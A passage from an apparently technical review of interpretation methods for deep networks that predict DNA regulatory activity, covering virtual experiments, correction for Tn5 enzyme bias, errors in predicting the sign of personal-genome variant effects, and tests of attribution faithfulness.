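Part of the drop in the last column may come from how the team counts sites. A position counts only if its attention weight is at least 0.9, and the weights in each attention head add up to 1, so each head can yield at most one position. With four heads in each of three layers, the accessibility networks can yield at most 12 positions per 500-base sequence. That limit seems unlikely to explain a figure as low as 1.4%. The conventional method, which scans for TF-MoDISco's motifs, found even fewer sites in these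 two accessibility datasets.

ARGMINN's list of motifs looks better than its list of sites. For the liver protein FOXA2, it found motifs of known partner proteins that TF-MoDISco missed. On the real data it also produced far fewer "extraneous" motifs (2 against 41 for the leukaemia cell line in the table). But the team counted a motif as extraneous if it matched no known motif with support in the literature. That criterion is reasonable for an audit, but it is awkward for discovery because a motif for an unknown regulator would count as an error.

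Genetic variants that affect accessibility provide better evidence of biological validity. ARGMINN was more accurate than the other networks at distinguishing variants that cause a change in accessibility from those only correlated with one.

As a model explanation, ARGMINN is a partial improvement. Its filters resemble motifs much more closely than ordinary filters do, although the team still draws each one by averaging the sequences that activate it. Attention weights show which motifs the network attends to but not how it uses them, because a small conventional neural network processes the result before adding it to the memory, and its weights are no easier to read than any others. Tseng and colleagues prove that ARGMINN can represent any rule about motifs that first-order logic can express, but this does not guarantee that training will find the rule or that a person could read it from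 the weights.

The two goals also conflict over what the network should learn. Tseng and colleagues attribute ARGMINN's slightly lower accuracy on real data to its reliance on motifs instead of "spurious signals", which they say include base composition and exceptionally rare motifs. If they are right that these signals are uninformative about regulation, ignoring them helps biological inference. But Weilert and colleagues treat base composition as part of what makes an enhancer accessible. As with the attribution prior, a network designed to disregard composition cannot show whether composition matters for regulation.

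ARGMINN's readable motifs also explain only ARGMINN, not what Borzoi or AlphaGenome computes, even if all three predict the same peak. The overlap penalty is easier to transfer. Adding it to an ordinary convolutional network made the first-layer filters readable too, but not the later layers, which combine the motifs into a prediction.

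## Virtual experiments and the gap between assay and cell

ARGMINN's filters are easier to read than an ordinary network's, but reading a motif doesn't show how much it matters or whether it works alone. To find out, researchers design DNA sequences and run a trained network on them. Nagai and colleagues call a network used this way a virtual assay because it stands in for the laboratory experiment that supplied its training data. In a virtual experiment, researchers deliberately change the input and treat the predicted effect as if they had measured it. The simplest kind is in silico mutagenesis, but researchers can also delete a whole motif, move it, or insert it into DNA where it never occurs.

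### Removing a motif and inserting it

A necessity test removes a motif from a natural sequence, usually by overwriting it with random bases. If the predicted signal falls, the network's prediction depends on the motif there. A sufficiency test inserts the motif into random sequences. If the predicted signal rises, the motif can produce the effect without its usual neighbours.

The tests can give opposite results for the same motif. In the table, every network except the last predicts 0 for a sequence with neither of two motifs and 1 for a sequence with both.

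| What the network computes | Drop after removing one motif from a sequence with both | Rise after inserting one motif into a sequence with neither |
|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either motif is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both motifs are needed | 1 | 0 |
| The network ignores this motif | 0 | 0 |

If a necessity test removes a motif and the network's prediction doesn't drop, the network may not use the motif, or saturation may hide its effect because the sequence contains a substitute. Inserting the motif can show which. Similarly, a motif that has no effect in random DNA may still be essential next to its partner, which removing it there would reveal.

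The random bases that overwrite a motif may form a new one, and an inserted motif may break something already there. Researchers therefore repeat the change in many sequences and average the results.

### Global importance analysis

Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, turned this averaging into a standard procedure. Take *N* background sequences, run the network on each with and without the pattern, and average the differences:

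global importance ≈ (1/*N*) × Σₙ [*f*(*x*ₙ with the pattern) − *f*(*x*ₙ)]

Here is an invented example with four backgrounds and the motif AGATAA:

| Background | Predicted reads without the motif | Predicted reads with the motif | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| **Average** | 4 | 12 | **8** |

The global importance of the motif is 8 reads. An attribution map of background 3 alone would have suggested a weaker motif.

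Koo and colleagues tried the method on ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds short pieces of RNA. The data came from RNAcompete, an experiment that exposes a protein to about 241,000 designed RNAs in a test tube. The protein RBFOX1 binds the motif UGCAUG (RNA has the base U where DNA has T), but mutagenesis maps showed that the network also gave high scores to some sequences with only imperfect copies. The team suspected that the effects of several weak sites could add up, so they inserted one, two and three copies of a weak site, AGAAUG, into 1,000 synthetic sequences. Predicted binding rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The increase was smaller when two sites were very close, as one would expect if the bound proteins obstructed each other.

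The method can also search for motifs. When the team inserted every possible six-base pattern, UGCAUG ranked highest. They then changed its letters one at a time and compared the predicted effects with binding strengths measured separately in a physical experiment. The two correlated significantly, which is independent evidence that the network had learned RBFOX1's preferences.

Another protein, VTS1, binds its motif when the RNA folds into a hairpin and the motif lies in the loop. ResidualBind receives only the sequence, with no information about folding. The team designed RNAs that would form a hairpin and put the motif either in the loop or in the paired stem. The network predicted stronger binding when the motif was in the loop, so it had learned to recognise something about the fold.

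Koo and colleagues don't know why adding G and C near one end of the RNA raised the predicted binding in nearly all of the 244 RNAcompete experiments. They point out that many steps of the laboratory protocol could produce the effect. Its presence across so many different proteins also suggests that the protocol is the cause. The virtual experiment showed that the networks respond to G and C at that end, but it could not show whether the proteins do.

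The choice of background sequences matters too. The team's results held for all seven kinds it used, including shuffled RNAs, sequences drawn from the average base frequencies at each position, and real RNAs grouped by how strongly they bound. This was a favourable case, because the designers of RNAcompete made its sequences diverse, and almost any random RNA resembles them. For a network trained on the genome, random DNA is much less like the training data.

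### Fitting a simpler model with SQUID

Global importance analysis measures one chosen pattern in many sequences. SQUID does the reverse and maps how a network responds in the neighbourhood of one chosen sequence. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, describe three steps:

1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, changing each base with a probability of 10%, and run the network on all of them.
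2. Fit a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model with readable parameters, to the network's predictions.
3. Draw the parameters as a heat map or as letters of different heights.

The heavy mutation is meant to reveal redundant motifs, which single-base changes can miss. When each base has a 10% chance of mutating, a seven-base motif survives intact in 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the copies. If a sequence has two such motifs, about 27% of the copies lose both. If either motif is enough for the network, its predictions would not respond to single-base changes but would drop sharply in that 27%.

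In its basic form, the surrogate adds up one effect per base and passes the total through a curve:

*h*(*x*) = *θ*₀ + Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)

prediction ≈ *g*(*h*(*x*))

Here *θ*ᵢ(*s*) is the effect of base *s* at position *i*, and *g* is a curve that can level off. The curve matters because damage to a motif doesn't add up indefinitely. For the transcription factor AP-1, which binds TGAGTCA, Seitz and colleagues found that almost any two mutations in the motif brought the prediction close to background. Suppose the network predicts 5 for the intact motif, 2 after one mutation and 1 after two or more. A straight line through the first two values would predict −1 after two mutations, but *g* can level off at 1. In a representative sequence, a surrogate explained 58% of the variance in the network's predictions without the curve and 86% with it. SQUID also models how widely the predictions scatter around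 the curve, which can vary.

A more elaborate surrogate includes effects for pairs of bases, which can reveal cooperation between motifs. A stretch of 100 bases has 400 single-base effects but 79,200 pair effects, because there are 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 16 combinations of letters. Nagai and colleagues note that the computation required limits such analyses to a few regions of interest.

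The team compared SQUID with other methods by measuring how much each method's scores for a motif varied between 50 genomic sequences that contained it. SQUID's scores were usually the most consistent, across several transcription factors and three networks. Consistency alone is weak evidence, because a method that gave the motif identical scores in every sequence would be perfectly consistent, even though a motif's real effect can depend on the surrounding sequence. The team also found that SQUID improved predictions of the effects of single-letter variants, which is better evidence of biological validity.

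The surrogate also averages over erratic jumps in the network's predictions, which can make the explanation more accurate about the cell but makes it less faithful to the network. Running the network on an exact mutation is a safer way to explain the network's score for that mutation than using the surrogate.

### Grouping mutated sequences with SEAM

SQUID describes each neighbourhood with a single set of parameters, but a few mutations may change which motifs the network relies on. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SEAM, which looks for such changes. SEAM starts from the same kind of library of 100,000 mutated copies, but computes an attribution map for every copy. It then clusters the maps, averages each cluster, and checks which mutations its members share. Because SEAM clusters whole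 maps of one region, rather than short pieces of maps from different places in the genome as TF-MoDISco does, the arrangement of motifs stays visible.

A position's entropy, a measure of its variability, within a cluster indicates its role. With a 10% mutation rate, an unimportant position has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. If the entropy is near zero, nearly every sequence in the cluster has the same base there, so the cluster depends on that base. If it is well above 0.63, the cluster consists of sequences in which mutations have broken a motif at that position.

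In a fruit-fly enhancer, the sequences in one cluster shared a single mutation that turned an activating AP-1 motif into a binding site for the repressor TTK, and their predicted activity dropped sharply. In another cluster, two mutations moved the AP-1 motif three bases to the right with little change in predicted activity. SQUID's additive scores would blend these cases with all the others.

SEAM also separates the parts of a map that mutations change easily from a diffuse background that they barely affect. At the promoter of the human gene *PPIF*, the background followed the share of G and C, a pattern that a motif list omits. The background was nearly the same in networks trained on ATAC-seq and on DNase-seq, and the SEAM team concludes that it probably reflects biology and not an artefact. The agreement makes a quirk of either enzyme a less likely explanation, but it cannot exclude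 a bias in the steps that both assays share, such as copying and sequencing the DNA fragments.

### A cause of the prediction or a cause in the cell

In natural DNA, motifs that occur together are hard to tell apart. Virtual experiments solve this problem for the network, because the researcher decides which sequences get the motif and randomises everything else. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, connect global importance to the average causal effect, the quantity that a randomised trial estimates:

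average causal effect = E[*y* after inserting the pattern] − E[*y*]

The formula gives the pattern's effect in the experiment if *y* is a laboratory measurement of the designed sequences, and its effect on the prediction if *y* is the network's output. A plot of the results looks the same in either case. Koo and Ploenzke write that the patterns a network learns "are not proof of biological mechanisms", and they recommend following up any new finding in the laboratory.

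How far the two effects differ depends on the network's errors. Let *e*(*x*) be the prediction for a sequence minus the value that an experiment would give on average. Then

predicted effect − measured effect = (average *e* with the pattern) − (average *e* without it)

In the AGATAA example, the network predicted 4 reads without the motif and 12 with it, an effect of 8 reads. Suppose the laboratory would measure 2 and 6, an effect of 4. The predictions are then too high by 2 reads without the motif and by 6 with it, so the virtual experiment overstates the effect by 4 reads. If both predictions had been 2 reads too high, the estimated effect would have been correct. A virtual experiment can therefore estimate an effect correctly even if the network is inaccurate, provided the error stays the same when the sequence changes. Good accuracy on natural DNA does not guarantee a correct estimate,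 because the network may make new errors on the altered sequences.

Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model later encounters a distribution shift. Nagai and colleagues describe the forms that matter for regulatory DNA:

| What changes | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sequences | Covariate shift | Using a network trained on the reference genome to score mutations or designed enhancers |
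| The measurement | Label shift | Comparing an accessibility network's predictions with a reporter assay |
| The relation between sequence and activity | Concept shift | Using a network trained on blood cells to draw conclusions about neurons |

They warn that a network that generalises poorly can produce misleading interpretations even when the interpretation method works as intended. Running a virtual experiment on several kinds of background, as in the RNAcompete study, shows whether the result depends on the background, but not whether the network is right, since the network can make the same mistake on every background.

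### The motif of the ATAC-seq enzyme

The enzyme in ATAC-seq, called Tn5, has its own sequence preferences, so the exact positions of the reads depend partly on the enzyme.

An ordinary network learns these preferences. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari and colleagues trained an enlarged version of BPNet on ATAC-seq data from a leukaemia cell line. They ran TF-MoDISco separately on the attribution scores for the network's two outputs, the total number of reads in a region and the profile, meaning how those reads are distributed along it. The motifs for the total belonged to familiar transcription factors such as GATA, CTCF and SP1. Several motifs for the profile matched no known factor, and the most prominent of these closely resembled Tn5's sequence preference.

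These motifs were correct as explanations of the model, because the enzyme's preference helped the network predict where the reads fall. It would be wrong to infer that an unknown protein binds the motif and regulates accessibility, and even an experiment in cells might not expose that mistake. If someone edited the Tn5 motif in a cell's DNA and repeated the ATAC-seq, the cuts would shift much as the network predicted. The motif does cause part of the measured signal, but through the enzyme that the researchers added rather than through anything the cell does.

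ChromBPNet, which the team built in response, has two parts. The team first trains a small bias model only on background regions with very few reads, where transcription factors leave little trace and most of the pattern comes from Tn5. They inspect the model's motifs to make sure none belongs to a transcription factor. They then freeze its weights, scale its output to the data, and train a larger network alongside it on both peaks and background. Because the frozen model already accounts for Tn5, the larger network has to fit what is left.

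Cakmakci and Li (2026), in *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, spell out how the two parts combine. The networks predict total reads on a logarithmic scale, so ChromBPNet converts the totals back, adds them and takes the logarithm again:

log total = log(exp(*c*bias) + exp(*c*main))

For the profile, it adds the two networks' raw scores at each position and converts the sums into shares of the reads:

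share(*i*) = exp(*b*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*b*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ)

Here *b*ᵢ comes from the bias model and *r*ᵢ from the main network. Adding scores before taking exponentials multiplies the two influences. Here is an invented example with three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme preference, exp(*b*) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Main network, exp(*r*) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2 | 4 | 1 |
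| Predicted share of reads | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Share without the bias model | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Position 2 has the most reads only because Tn5 cuts there more readily. After training, researchers disconnect the bias model and interpret the main network alone, which ranks position 1 highest.

### Does the correction work?

The Tn5 motifs disappeared from the TF-MoDISco results once the team disconnected the bias model. This confirms that ChromBPNet separated Tn5 bias from the rest of the signal, but it doesn't show that the remaining signal is biological.

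A negative control is more convincing. GM12878, a line of human immune cells, doesn't produce GATA proteins, so a GATA1 motif should leave no footprint there (a dip in the number of cuts where a bound protein shields the DNA). The team inserted the motif into random sequences and averaged the predicted profiles, much as in global importance analysis. Even after averaging, the uncorrected predictions showed a footprint identical to the one the bias model produced by itself, which would have wrongly suggested that the cells make a GATA protein. The corrected predictions showed no footprint.

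The team also compared ATAC-seq with DNase-seq, which uses a different enzyme. They measured how much the profiles differed using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

| Profiles compared in the leukaemia cell line | Distance between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq |
|---|---|
| Measured | 0.81 |
| Predicted, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| Predicted, corrected | 0.26 |

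The first improvement comes from smoothing, because a prediction lacks the random gaps of a real sequencing run. The second comes from removing the enzymes' preferences. The corrected footprints still differed between proteins, with deep ones for CTCF and shallow ones for NFYB, for instance, so the assays did not agree merely because every profile had been flattened. Footprint depths also matched closely between the assays (correlation 0.98).

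Protein-binding data also support the correction. At CTCF sites in a liver cell line, ChromBPNet's contribution scores correlated with those of a network trained on CTCF ChIP-seq data at above 0.89. Scores from TOBIAS, an established program that searches for footprints and corrects for Tn5 bias, reached only 0.2.

The method still assumes that Tn5 has the same preferences in closed chromatin, where researchers train the bias model, as in open chromatin, where they apply it. That isn't guaranteed, because Tn5's behaviour depends on how the DNA is packaged. A bias model trained on purified DNA removed only part of the bias and left a spurious preference for G and C. *ChromBPNet* advises users to check the motifs again for each new dataset.

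The Tn5 case shows that a faithful explanation of an accurate network can still be wrong about the cell, because the network is trained to predict the measurement, which reflects the assay as well as the cell. With more ATAC-seq data, the network would only learn Tn5's sequence preference more precisely. Correcting the inference requires a model of the assay, a second assay with different flaws, or a control with a known result.

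### How much DNA a predicted track reveals

Researchers can look for Tn5's motif because they know which sequences the enzyme prefers. Cakmakci and Li propose a test that doesn't require such knowledge. They hide some letters of a DNA sequence and train a separate network to guess them from the ATAC-seq track and the remaining letters. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

| Track used for guessing | All letters hidden | 10–20% of letters hidden |
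|---|---|---|
| Measured ATAC-seq | About 50% correct | About 68% correct |
| Predicted by AlphaGenome or a BPNet model | About 68–72% correct | About 99% correct |

Predicted tracks reveal far more about the underlying DNA than measured tracks do. This was also true of ChIP-seq for the protein ELF1, where guesses about the DNA were about 90% correct with predicted tracks and 42% with measured ones. The difference remained even when the researchers shuffled the DNA before making the predictions.

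Some difference is expected because a network calculates its track from the DNA, without the randomness of real reads. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChromBPNet's corrected predictions also lack this randomness, yet their results were much closer to those for measured data. Cakmakci and Li suggest that training in stages reduces the excess. They cautiously describe the result as a discrepancy found by their test, and haven't established what it means for motif discovery. A standard comparison of profile shapes would have missed it. Among the ATAC-seq models they tested, ChromBPNet's corrected profiles revealed the least about the DNA but also matched the measured profiles least well, which is expected because they exclude the enzyme's contribution.

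The study also includes an attempt to repair existing models without retraining them. An editing network adjusts the profiles predicted by AlphaGenome or BPNet to make them reveal about as much of the DNA sequence as real measurements do. This closed part of the gap, but the edited profiles matched the measured ones less well, especially in strong peaks. Giving the editing network some of the DNA sequence as input recovered part of the lost accuracy.

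The editor's "debiasing" makes predictions more like the assay's output, which includes Tn5's preference, whereas debiasing in ChromBPNet is meant to remove that preference. An edited profile might therefore predict the result of an ATAC-seq experiment better without describing the cell better. It would also no longer be AlphaGenome's own output, so an explanation of AlphaGenome should start from the unedited profile.

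### The right variant with the wrong sign

With Tn5, the network predicts the measurement correctly, but the measurement is misleading. In virtual experiments on personal genomes, the network itself is wrong, even though the sequences are only slightly altered. Two people's versions of a gene may differ by a few hundred letters in 200,000, a much smaller change than inserting motifs into random DNA.

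Yet the 2023 studies of personal genomes found that models often get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer, then the leading model. For each gene, they inserted each person's variants into the reference sequence, ran Enformer on both of the person's copies, averaged the results and compared them with expression measured in the brain. Across genes, Enformer's predictions correlated with average expression at 0.58. When the 839 people were compared within each gene, the correlation ranged from −0.76 to 0.84, with a mean of 0.01 over 6,825 genes. It was statistically significant for 598 genes but negative for 195 of those, meaning that Enformer tended to predict higher expression for people who had lower expression.

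The approach worked well for the gene *DDX11*. The correlation was 0.85, and mutagenesis traced Enformer's predictions to a single variant, which a statistical analysis of human populations had already identified as the cause. For *GSTM3*, however, the correlation was −0.49.

The failures are not due to missing information in the DNA. PrediXcan, a much simpler method, fits a separate linear model to the common variants near each gene, using people whose expression is known. It made significant predictions for 921 of 1,570 genes, compared with 162 for Enformer, and never got the direction wrong. However, it doesn't model motifs and can't predict the effect of a variant absent from its training data.

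Sasse and colleagues then used attribution scores to investigate Enformer's errors. For 95% of the genes they examined, adding up the scores of a person's variants gave a reasonable approximation of Enformer's prediction, so the scores were largely faithful to the model. In 85% of 256 genes, five or fewer variants accounted for most of the predicted differences between people. Where Enformer got the direction of these differences wrong, its scores for these variants almost always had the opposite sign from their association with expression in people. Most of the variants lay close to the start of the gene, but few fell inside a coherent motif. The scores helped explain Enformer's errors, but they would have misled anyone who used them to decide whether a variant raises or lowers the gene's activity.

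Other models shared Enformer's problem. In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang and colleagues found that the four models they tested agreed more on how strongly a gene's predicted and measured expression were correlated than on whether the correlation was positive or negative. Genes with strong genetic effects had stronger correlations, but these were no more likely to be positive. The team concluded that the models can often identify an important variant without correctly predicting whether it raises or lowers expression. If so, virtual experiments with that generation of models were better evidence about which variants to study than about their effects.

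The likely reason is that the models learned from differences between genes and were trained on only one version of each gene. Sasse and colleagues suggest that differences between people may have different causes. Promoters largely determine which genes are active in a cell type, whereas distant regulatory elements seem to matter more for variation between people.

### What training on personal genomes changed

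An obvious remedy is to train networks on many people's genomes. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, did this with SAGE-net, a small convolutional network. It uses the reference sequence to predict a gene's average expression, and each person's own sequence to predict how their expression deviates from that average. They trained it on data from 689 people and tested it on others.

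For genes in the training data, SAGE-net predicted expression in new people about as well as PrediXcan. It also corrected the sign for *GSTM3*. The causal variant disrupts a repressive motif that resembles the binding site of the protein HLF. SAGE-net recognised this motif, which networks trained only on the reference genome had not.

Training SAGE-net on personal genomes did not improve its predictions for genes outside the training data, and it made the network steadily worse at predicting which of those genes are more active on average. Adding more training genes didn't help either, and it lowered accuracy for the original ones. Spiro and colleagues conclude that the network mostly learned which variants are predictive at each gene, without learning rules that apply to other genes.

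*BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from November, found the same pattern with simple linear models. It measures how much a person's own DNA helps:

personal sequence gain = correlation using the right person's DNA − correlation using another person's DNA

In data from 729 people, the gain was 0.062 for genes in the training data and practically zero for genes in new regions. Linear models are a weak test of what a deep network could learn, but SAGE-net's results support the same conclusion.

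Nagai and colleagues attribute this limit to human genetic variation. People's genomes are very similar, and neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so even a large cohort offers few independent comparisons. Results for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, fit this explanation. When Spiro and colleagues trained SAGE-net to predict methylation in up to 100,000 regions, its predictions for new people did improve in regions left out of its training. The wider range of sequences may have helped, though methylation may also be easier to predict than expression, which depends on many more steps.

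The meaning of a corrected sign therefore depends on the gene. For *GSTM3*, the network had measurements from hundreds of people with and without the variant, so the virtual experiment mostly reproduces a real comparison. For a new gene, the virtual experiment is still an extrapolation.

### AlphaGenome and the direction of effects

AlphaGenome improved predictions of personal gene expression without training on personal genomes. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) compared it with Enformer on 300 genes in up to 50 tissues, using data from 953 people.

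| Model | Positive correlations | Negative correlations | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 1,557 | 1,873 | 45% |
| AlphaGenome | 2,459 | 971 | 72% |

Each correlation is for one gene in one tissue. For the gene *CUTALP* in the lung, the correlation went from −0.81 to 0.82. The counts include weak correlations that could be due to chance, and the same gene often appears in several tissues, so the table overstates the independent evidence. Models trained directly on people's expression data still did better overall.

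Shen also examined *ABI3*, a gene for which AlphaGenome and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted expression in skin cells about equally well, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.46. Both models gave the most weight to the same variant, which makes it a good candidate for an experiment. The random forest also relied on a second variant that had almost no effect on AlphaGenome's predictions, and AlphaGenome responded to two others that the random forest didn't use, so each of these three variants has support from only one model.

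AlphaGenome's own evaluation suggests that the size of an effect is now harder to predict than its direction. Avsec and colleagues compared predicted and observed effects for 17,675 variants that statistical analysis had linked to gene expression. The rank correlation was 0.50 with the signs included, but only 0.10 when they were ignored. AlphaGenome can often predict whether such a variant raises or lowers expression, but it is poor at ranking variants by the size of the effect.

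Predictions are better for effects closer to the DNA. For variants that alter chromatin accessibility, the ordinary correlation was 0.74 for signed effects and 0.45 for unsigned effects, compared with 0.39 and 0.20 for expression. Huang and colleagues had asked whether models misjudge a variant's local effect or how that effect carries over to the gene. These figures suggest that models are now worse at the second, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of variants differ. A virtual experiment on accessibility near a variant therefore deserves more confidence than one on the activity of a gene.

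Users can also restrict themselves to large predicted effects. Avsec and colleagues chose score thresholds above which AlphaGenome predicted the correct direction for 80% or 90% of the expression-linked variants, and made no prediction for the rest. Those rates apply to variants that population data had already linked to a gene's expression. Researchers may not know whether a newly discovered mutation has any effect.

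## Testing faithfulness and biological validity separately

Researchers test whether an attribution map is faithful by changing the bases it ranks highest and rerunning the network. They need measurements that did not come from the network to test whether the map is biologically valid. Genomics papers often include neither test and instead show a few maps in which a familiar motif stands out.

### A test for each goal

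The usual faithfulness test is the deletion curve. Researchers mask the highest-scoring bases first, typically by replacing them with N, the letter for an unknown base. They then mask more and more of the sequence and record the prediction at each step. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should fall early, which makes the area under the curve small. The area means little without a comparison, such as masking in random order. Here is an invented example for a network that predicts the probability of binding:

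| Share of bases masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

An insertion curve starts from a fully masked sequence and restores the highest-scoring bases first, so a fast rise is good.

Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have defined faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction drops without the top features, and sufficiency is how close it stays to the original with only those features. The two can give opposite results, just as removing and inserting a motif can. Another definition requires the scores to add up to the change in the prediction. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT meet this requirement by construction, whichever features they highlight.

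All these tests involve only the network. Evidence of biological validity could come from binding sites measured in a separate assay, or from mutating motifs in living cells, as the BPNet team did with a Sox2 and a Nanog motif.

Researchers also check whether explanations are stable across methods or retrained networks. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness or validity, because methods can share a flaw and retrained networks can share an error, as the five Basenji2 networks did. An explanation that changes between retrained networks may still be faithful to each one, since the networks themselves may differ. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, researchers retrained P-NET, a network whose units stand for genes and pathways, 50 times with different starting weights. The importance scores varied, and there was no more reason to trust the originally published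 scores, which came from one random seed, than the others.

### How 3,575 papers checked their explanations

Zhou and colleagues searched a literature database for papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mentioned interpretability, machine learning and genomics. They used a language model to identify how explanations were checked in each of the 3,575 papers. One team member also labelled 100 of the papers by hand, and these labels matched the model's 98% of the time.

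Of the papers, 86% used a single interpretation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, checked them with laboratory experiments. Most showed one to three successes and typically didn't report whether other cases had failed.

The search terms included "protein" and "gene expression", so the survey covers much more than networks that read DNA, and the percentages for DNA networks alone may be different. Using a single method isn't always a fault, because someone who wants to know how a particular mutation changes a prediction needs only in silico mutagenesis. Leaving out failures is harder to excuse, because readers shown three good maps can't tell whether those were three out of three or three out of a thousand.

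### An audit of five transcription factors

To show what these habits can hide, Zhou and colleagues audited three genomic foundation models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). Developers train a foundation model on large amounts of general data, then adapt, or fine-tune, it to a task. Here the task was to distinguish ChIP-seq peaks from other DNA for five transcription factors. CTCF and MAX were the easy cases. SP1 and TBP tested whether base composition misleads the methods, and GATA1 tested whether the methods can locate a short motif.

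The team applied in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian to each network. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of a sequence. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the network's predictions at the others.

The methods often disagreed. Mutagenesis and LIME had the highest average rank correlation of any pair, 0.373, and integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian had the lowest, −0.021. The team also compared each pair's lists of 20 highest-scoring positions, dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. By this measure, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, with an average of 0.494.

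Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which understates the agreement. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different ones, and 13/27 is 0.48, so the best pair shared about two thirds of their top positions. The rank correlations also cover every base in the sequence, including hundreds that hardly matter and whose order may be mostly noise. Still, most pairs agreed less well than this one, and a reader who sees only one map can't tell how well it agrees with the others.

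In the deletion test, integrated gradients had the smallest area for most factors in NTv3, although results varied widely between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the area was close to 1 for every method, meaning the network kept predicting binding as the highest-scoring bases were removed.

To test biological validity, the team took the highest-scoring motif-length stretch of each sequence and measured how much of the known binding site, taken from the UniBind database, it covered.

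| Factor | Accuracy of NTv3 | Typical share of the site covered |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0% | Over 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4 for most methods |
| MAX | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 85.3% | Near 0 |

NTv3 was almost as accurate for SP1 as for MAX, but its maps for SP1 almost never highlighted the binding site. UniBind is not a fully independent benchmark, because it locates sites by searching ChIP-seq peaks for matches to a protein's motif. If a network had learned something true about binding outside the motif, a comparison with UniBind would not count it as correct.

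### When the network doesn't use the motif

The SP1 and TBP results may mean that the methods failed to find a motif the networks used, or that the networks did not use it. In the second case, a map that highlighted the motif would misrepresent the network, even though it would look right to a biologist.

The networks in the audit could have used the share of G and C as a shortcut for telling peaks from negative examples, because Zhou and colleagues matched the two only by chromosome and length. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) fine-tuned their own versions of HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 for the same five factors, using negatives matched for G and C. They explained the networks with integrated gradients.

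They also corrected the motif scores for luck. If a motif has length *L* and the sequence has length *N*, a randomly placed stretch of length *L* covers, on average, about this share of the motif:

chance = *L* / (*N* − *L* + 1)

corrected score = (observed share − chance) / (1 − chance)

For CTCF, which has a 19-base motif, the chance level in a 512-base sequence is 19/494, or 3.8%. Binding sites tend to lie near the middle of a peak, so Han and Kim used a higher chance level, 7.0% for CTCF. A corrected score of 0 means the map located the motif no better than chance.

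The table also shows how far the network beat the best simple classifier based on short DNA words, measured by AUC. AUC is an accuracy score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the average predicted probability of binding.

| Factor | Corrected motif score | AUC advantage over short words | Prediction for real sites | Prediction for random DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
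| CTCF | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| GATA1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| MAX | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| TBP | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| SP1 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

For SP1 and TBP, counting short words worked nearly as well as the network, and the network gave random DNA a higher probability of binding than real binding sites. It could evidently make its predictions largely without the motif. A more likely cue is the pair CG, which is rare in most human DNA but common at promoters and in random sequences. The overall share of G and C wasn't the cue, because a classifier that used only that share was barely better than guessing.

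The deletion test supports this reading. Masking the bases that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the SP1 and TBP predictions more than masking random bases did, by 1.02 and 1.19 standard deviations. The maps missed the motif completely but still identified bases that mattered to the network, so they were at least partly faithful. They belong with the statements that are true of the network but false of the genome. Such a map is useful for auditing the network because it exposes the shortcut, but it would not help a biologist find SP1's motif.

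Composition can also affect genomic language models. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, studied bacterial promoters, in which a stretch rich in A and T can make up for a weak motif, but only in the right place. They gave five language models pairs of sequences with the same letters, one with this stretch in place and one with it moved. The models assigned the working version a higher probability in 40–52% of pairs, which is about chance. In the three models tested further, the probability rose with the share of A and T (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

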